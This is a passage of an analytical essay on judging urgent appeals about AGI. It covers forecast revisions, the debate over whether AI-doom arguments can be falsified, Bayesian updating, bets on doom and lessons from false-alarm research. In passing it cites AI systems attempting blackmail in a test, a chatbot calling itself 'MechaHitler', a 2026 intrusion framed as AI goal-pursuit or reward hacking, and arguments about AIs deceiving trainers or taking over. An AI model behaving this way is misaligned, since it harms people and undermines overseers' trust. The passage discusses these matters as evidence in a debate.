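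The work should also fit the time available. Humans in Control, a grassroots group founded in January 2026, is seeking volunteers and money to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American election. That schedule is sensible if AGI is likely to come in the 2030s, but far too slow if Hinton is right that Congress has only a year. A supporter who finds both his deadline and the plan convincing should notice the conflict, although it can be reasonable to back the plan in case he is wrong.

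A group can fail any of these tests through haste or lack of staff, so failing one doesn't prove bad faith.

### Two appeals when forecasts moved later

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's group moved its forecast coding date later by three to five years. PauseAI's article and MIRI's fundraiser were both public at the time.

An earlier version of PauseAI's article gave 2027 as the Metaculus forecast for a weak form of AGI, and PauseAI later changed this to 2026. In January 2026 the article still gave 2026. It also still quoted Kokotajlo's 15% chance of AGI in 2024, although that year had ended without AGI, and it did not mention that his group had just changed its forecast dates. By July the Metaculus median was August 2028.

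Lengthening a timeline this much matters for a request based on the chance that superintelligence is months away. With a constant hazard rate, a median date one year away implies about a 29% chance of arrival within six months. If the median moves to four years away, that chance falls to about 8%. Someone could still want a pause at 8%, but they ought to say that the figure has dropped.

Also in PauseAI's defence, a campaign that had rewritten its demands in December would have had to rewrite them again by spring, because Kokotajlo's group moved its dates earlier again in April 2026. Volunteers may not have got round to updating the article, and PauseAI admits in its separate list of forecasts that past experts were too optimistic about AI. A bigger problem is that governments could hardly negotiate and enforce a worldwide pause within months, so if superintelligence were that close, the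 campaign would almost certainly fail. The case for the campaign depends on the chance that superintelligence is several years away, which the article's closing appeal doesn't mention.

MIRI's fundraiser contained no forecast to revise. Its article for policymakers does give a rough range, from which a reader can estimate a probability. If being "surprised" by a wait of more than 20 years means giving it less than a 10% chance, then, assuming a constant hazard rate, that rate is at least 11.5% a year and the chance of superintelligence within five years is at least 44%. This is a reader's inference, and MIRI says it has no formal method for calculating a year. A shift of three to five years fits within a range this wide, so MIRI had little reason to change its request that December.

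MIRI has timed its fundraising more by its reserves than by AGI forecasts. It ran no fundraisers for six years because donors had been generous in 2020 and 2021, even though forecasts of the time until AGI shortened considerably in that period and ChatGPT greatly increased public interest. An organisation that used urgency mainly to raise money would probably have held fundraisers in those years. MIRI expected to have $10 million at the end of 2025 and to spend about $8 million the following year. It sought $6 million so that it would have two years of spending in reserve.

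Two years of reserves suit the work MIRI described, such as hiring spokespeople and turning a draft treaty into specific legislative steps. They are consistent with MIRI's stated uncertainty, and would make little sense for a group that was sure the end was months away. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* puts the total at about $3.4 million, including the matching grant. This was 56% of the goal but the best result in MIRI's history. The fundraiser didn't include an estimate of how likely superintelligence was within those two years, so donors who wanted one would have had to work it out from the article for policymakers.

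## Whether urgency without a date can be tested

The month before MIRI's fundraiser, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no observation could refute the theory that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hold about why AI is dangerous. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have a financial interest in the theory being wrong.

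### The charge about danger

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AIs preferences very different from people's, and that such AIs, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues want predictions about the weaker systems that come first, and they call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They admit that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence.

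They also object to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because companies trained it to seem friendly. The critics answer that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody suspects this without specific evidence.

In reply, S.K. points out in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no existing AI could take over the world or survive without people. An AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now, so it means little that none has tried. The colleague with the cookies, by contrast, could poison the office today.

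Another reply, in the comments on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay, is that logical arguments count as evidence. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a superhuman AI might think of it too. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't justify the near certainty in the book's title.

Defenders sometimes add that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. You can be sure a strong chess program will beat you even if you can't predict its moves. But people who are nearly certain how things will end should usually be able to predict something along the way. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, can also tell you where to look for it next month.

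In their online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of misbehaviour by present AI systems as signs of alien drives, including blackmail in a test and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues think these failings resemble human ones. S.K. replies by pointing to the language model GPT-4o's strange obsession with spirals. Unless both sides agree beforehand on what would count as alien, either can claim almost any result as support for its view.

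Anyone who counts misbehaviour as evidence for a theory must also count its absence as evidence against the theory. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of attempting blackmail in a certain test if the theory is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. Seeing blackmail doubles the odds that the theory is right, and not seeing it cuts them by about 43%. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been a better test if both sides had published such numbers in advance. Without them, one side can call it an AI pursuing goals nobody intended, and the other can call it reward hacking, a fault that Barnett and colleagues had already accepted as a plausible risk.

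The main disagreement is about whether evidence from weak systems applies to strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers get only one try, because nobody can observe how an AI behaves with the ability to take over until it has that ability. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs are comparable to Microsoft, in that they would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. If they are right, people will be able to test the danger claim while they can still correct mistakes. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the decisive test may come too late, which makes their theory very hard to check, though not false.

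None of this depends on when AGI arrives. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it rests on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI. Someone could answer all three without learning when AGI will arrive, or know that it will arrive in 2031 without knowing whether it will be dangerous.

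Two of the critics, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, have made a bet about dates. They win if no more than one of a list of AI milestones occurs by the end of 2029, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a question on the prediction site Manifold. An urgent appeal has to claim both that AGI is dangerous and that it may come soon, and the second claim is easier to test.

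### Why worry collects around unclear risks

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, noticed that people who study threats to humanity's survival tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Climate researchers have models with a decent track record and data on past temperature changes. People who study misaligned AI have loose analogies, abstract arguments, and observations of present systems that may differ greatly from future ones.

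Garfinkel suggests that someone who first hears of such a risk might reasonably give it a 10% chance of ending in disaster by default. If they could see the risk clearly, then about nine times out of ten they would become less worried. But they can be reassured this way only about risks they can analyse.

If twenty risks each have a 10% chance of being real, and ten are easy to analyse and ten are hard, analysis will clear about nine of the easy ones and confirm one. The hard ones will all stay at 10%. That leaves one confirmed danger and ten unclear ones to worry about, although the unclear ones started out no more likely to be real than the easy ones.

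Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worriers irrational. If you can't analyse a risk, you can't rule out that understanding it better would alarm you more, so it can make sense to work on it even if you think the effort will probably look "a bit misguided after the fact". He also notes that some people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, which seems to assume a high probability from the start. He starts from a low one and wants to see arguments for raising it. When evidence is scarce, people's conclusions depend largely on these starting points.

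The difficulty of analysing AGI can therefore explain why a 10% estimate hasn't fallen. It can't justify raising the estimate to 50%.

### What nine years without AGI show

A claim about timing can lose credibility without being refuted. In October 2017, when Yudkowsky's essay appeared, one person might have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and another a 50% chance within thirty. If each forecast assumes a constant hazard rate, the probability of no AGI within t years is 0.5^(t/5) for the first and 0.5^(t/30) for the second.

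| | 50% within five years | 50% within thirty years | Which view it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per year | 13.9% | 2.3% | |
| Chance of no AGI in nine years | 29% | 81% | The slower, by 2.8 to 1 |
| Chance of AGI within nine years | 71% | 19% | The faster, by 3.8 to 1 |

If AGI had not arrived by October 2026, someone who trusted the two views equally at the start should favour the slower one by about 2.8 to 1, or 74% to 26%, which is a real but modest shift. The ratio doubles every six years, so it would reach 10 to 1 after about twenty years from the start without AGI.

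Evidence of progress can outweigh the evidence from years without AGI. Suppose that, in a world still without AGI, the advances of the past nine years were five times as likely on the faster view as on the slower one. Multiplying this ratio by the one for the wait itself leaves the faster view ahead by about 1.8 to 1. Forecasters can therefore reasonably shorten their timelines even though AGI has not arrived. But the five is invented, and people who choose such a number afterwards can choose one that supports their view. Christiano avoided this by writing down in advance how much an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal would change his forecast.

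Disagreement over whether AGI has arrived weakens the test more. Over a fifth of the researchers in Cybernews's October 2026 poll said that AGI already existed. If they are right, the same nine years favour the faster view by 3.8 to 1, even though only the definition of AGI has changed. Either forecaster could avoid a bad result by changing the definition later, so they have to agree on one before they know the result.

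This calculation can't count against someone who said only that AGI was coming "soon", because "soon" doesn't imply any particular probability of waiting nine years. Readers may also disagree about what a vague forecast means. In 1951 an American intelligence report described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

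The claim that "AGI could arrive at any time" is even harder to refute, because it is true whether the hazard rate is 0.2% a year or 14%. Yudkowsky and Soares make a more testable claim on their book's website, where they say there is a strong chance that nobody will know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late for governments to act. An agreed warning that came in time would count against that claim.

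### Ways to commit

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts guesses about AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his sums, but an AGI forecast can't be checked this way because there are no records of a hundred civilisations that built AGI.

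A forecaster who can't name a date can still give probabilities of AGI for several different years. Critics can then see what her forecast implies for any period and update as years pass without AGI. If she also forecasts many nearer events, they can check whether the things she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. A poor record on those events is a reason for caution about her AGI forecast, though a good one doesn't guarantee good judgement about AGI.

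Conditional predictions can test a claim without naming a date. Another Manifold question, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, is about whether Yudkowsky would then admit that he was wrong. Traders put the chance at 34%. Survival in a largely automated economy would count heavily against his view whether it came in 2035 or 2085. But he makes an exception for a world that achieves breakthroughs in AI safety, so he and his critics would first have to agree on what counts as a breakthrough.

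Triggers commit people to actions as well as beliefs. Campaigners usually propose triggers for doing more, but an organisation can also name one for doing less. For example, it could promise to move half its budget to slower projects if AI systems still can't finish a month-long programming job by 2030. A fundraiser who made such a promise would lose something if AGI turned out to be distant.

Betting on a prediction gives people a reason to make it precise. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that American output per person would grow by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out their terms. They chose an official data series and will measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. They also agreed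 to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AIs.

At these odds, the bet breaks even if explosive growth has a 20% probability, or about 3% a year. We can roughly infer that MacAskill's side thinks the probability is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. The bet can't establish when AGI arrives, since AGI might exist for years before output grew so fast, but both sides should be able to tell who won.

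*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, by the George Mason University economist Bryan Caplan, describes a looser arrangement. Karnofsky, who thinks AI will transform the economy but is undecided whether the result will be good or bad, wins $5,000 if certain dramatic changes happen by the end of 2044. Caplan, who expects nothing dramatic soon, decides whether they happened, so the bet depends on him being honest enough to rule against himself.

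### The bet on the end of the world

Caplan's best-known bet on AI is with Yudkowsky. Caplan (2017) published the terms that January, nine months before the fire-alarm essay. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

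Caplan pays Yudkowsky $100 up front so that Yudkowsky can spend it before the catastrophe he expects. With an ordinary bet, Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings after the world ended.

The arrangement is therefore a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. A bank loan at a lower rate would have been better for Yudkowsky, however likely he thought the end of the world was.

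To infer his beliefs from the bet, we would need to know how much he prefers money now to money later. Suppose that, leaving doom aside, he would repay at most $129 in 2030 for $100 in 2017, which is 2% interest a year. The bet is then worth taking only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above about 35%. If he would pay 5.5% a year, it is worth taking at any probability above zero.

Yudkowsky gave another reason for the bet in the comments. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Trump, while Caplan kept winning. He thought it would be amusing to exploit this by getting Caplan to bet that the world would survive. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", but added that people might draw conclusions from his feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

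We won't learn much from the bet's result either. Suppose someone in 2017 gave AGI a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, and a 50% chance of ending the world if it arrived. She would have put the chance of survival to 2030 at about 76%. If people are still here then, the evidence favours a complete sceptic over her by only 1.3 to 1. We also won't learn whether she was wrong about the date or about the danger, because the bet combines the two.

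In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030, less than four years later. This bet is more informative because even someone willing to pay 5.5% annual interest would need to put the chance of doom by 2030 at about 40% to come out ahead.

Colbourn may also value the publicity. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, about an earlier bet, he wrote that the sum had to be significant to have an impact and that he had offered to go up to $250,000.

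Caplan thinks people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to do this. This is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain of doom within a few years. It is weaker against someone who puts the chance at 30%, because she will probably have to repay the debt. She may also care more about preventing the catastrophe than about enjoying the time before it.

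Trust also affects the price of these bets. In the comments under the reposting of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one man considered paying a stranger in advance and collecting in nine years if all was well. He wanted 1.92 times his money back to match the returns he expected from shares. He then guessed a 25% risk that the stranger would fail to pay for reasons unrelated to AI, which raised the figure to 2.56. The final odds therefore partly reflect how much he trusted the stranger, and can't be read purely as a forecast about AI.

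### The cost of naming a date

People who name dates risk being wrong in public. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports the impression that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. It was written because newcomers tended not to know about the failures. A dated error gives readers reason to trust the forecaster less, but it doesn't refute his later arguments, and Shariatmadari notes that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

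A missed date may also make people ignore later warnings, including warnings from others. Hanson has this fear about early alarm in general. Tornado researchers have studied this effect because roughly three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%.

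Later evidence is less worrying. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. People also overestimated how accurate the warnings were. The first study measured casualties and the second relied on what people said they did, so the two don't directly contradict each other, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

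*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015) is more useful to someone writing an appeal. In its experiment, participants received advice from a computer and decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They followed the advice less when it produced many more false alarms, though small differences in the rate didn't matter. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more and made better decisions. Giving probabilities may therefore protect trust better than leaving them out, at least when people see the results every day, which they won't with AGI forecasts.

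Climate campaigners have used dates much more than AI campaigners have. After the United Nations' climate panel reported in 2018 on limiting warming to 1.5°C, many began saying there were twelve years left to save the planet. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued against this in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), saying that climate change has no cliff edge in 2030 and that a fixed deadline could make extreme emergency measures look justified or leave people cynical once it had passed. They wanted the panel to challenge the deadline openly.

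Part of their argument carries over to AGI. Each extra bit of warming does some harm, so cutting emissions late is still worthwhile, and any single deadline is artificial. If AGI is dangerous on arrival, there is a real deadline, but nobody knows when it is. A campaigner who announces that 2028 is the last chance will lose credibility in 2029 even if the danger is real. One who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 has already said that it probably won't. Publishing probabilities reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because supporters and journalists may still shorten the forecast to "AGI by 2028".

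### Four questions for an urgent appeal

Readers can put four questions to any appeal that calls AGI urgent:

1. What does it predict, and who will judge whether that has happened?
2. How likely is AGI by each of several years and, separately, how likely is it to do serious harm?
3. How long does the proposed work take, and what do people lose by starting later?
4. What would make the request less urgent, and what would the organisation then do differently?

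Consider an invented charity that trains safety auditors to inspect AI companies. Its first appeal reads:

> AGI is coming, and no alarm will tell us when. It could be here sooner than anyone thinks. We are training the people who will keep it safe. Please give today, before it is too late.

Here is a version with probabilities:

> We use "AGI" to mean AI that can do any job done at a computer as well as a typical professional, and more cheaply. Three outside economists, named on our website, will judge whether it exists. We think there is a 10% chance that it will exist by the end of 2028, 30% by the end of 2033 and 50% by the end of 2040. If it arrives before companies have independent auditors, we think there is a 5% chance of a disaster that kills more than a million people. Our first auditors will need four years of training. We will publish new estimates every January. If our estimate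 for 2033 falls below 10%, we will stop expanding and offer a longer, cheaper course.

| Question | First appeal | Second appeal |
|---|---|---|
| What does it predict, and who judges? | "AGI", undefined; nobody | A defined ability; three named economists |
| How likely are arrival and harm? | "Sooner than anyone thinks"; no figure for harm | 10%, 30% and 50% by given years; 5% for a major disaster |
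| Why start now? | "Before it is too late" | Training takes four years |
| What would make it less urgent? | Nothing stated | A figure for 2033 below 10% |

The charity's dates correspond to a hazard rate of about 5% a year. At that rate, AGI has about an 18% chance of arriving before the first auditors finish training, and starting a year later would raise that chance to about 22%. A donor can compare this increase of four percentage points with whatever else her money could do in the meantime.

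The second appeal could still be badly wrong. The charity's forecast gives a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2033, so seven years without AGI would be only weak evidence against it. The 5% figure for a disaster is a guess, and Barnett and colleagues would rightly ask what results from present systems could change it. The charity could also keep its 2033 figure just above 10% to avoid cutting back, though it would have to do so in public every January. A donor who thinks the hazard rate is closer to 0.2% may like the idea of auditors, but she can see that she disagrees with the charity about the date and can reasonably give her money to something else.
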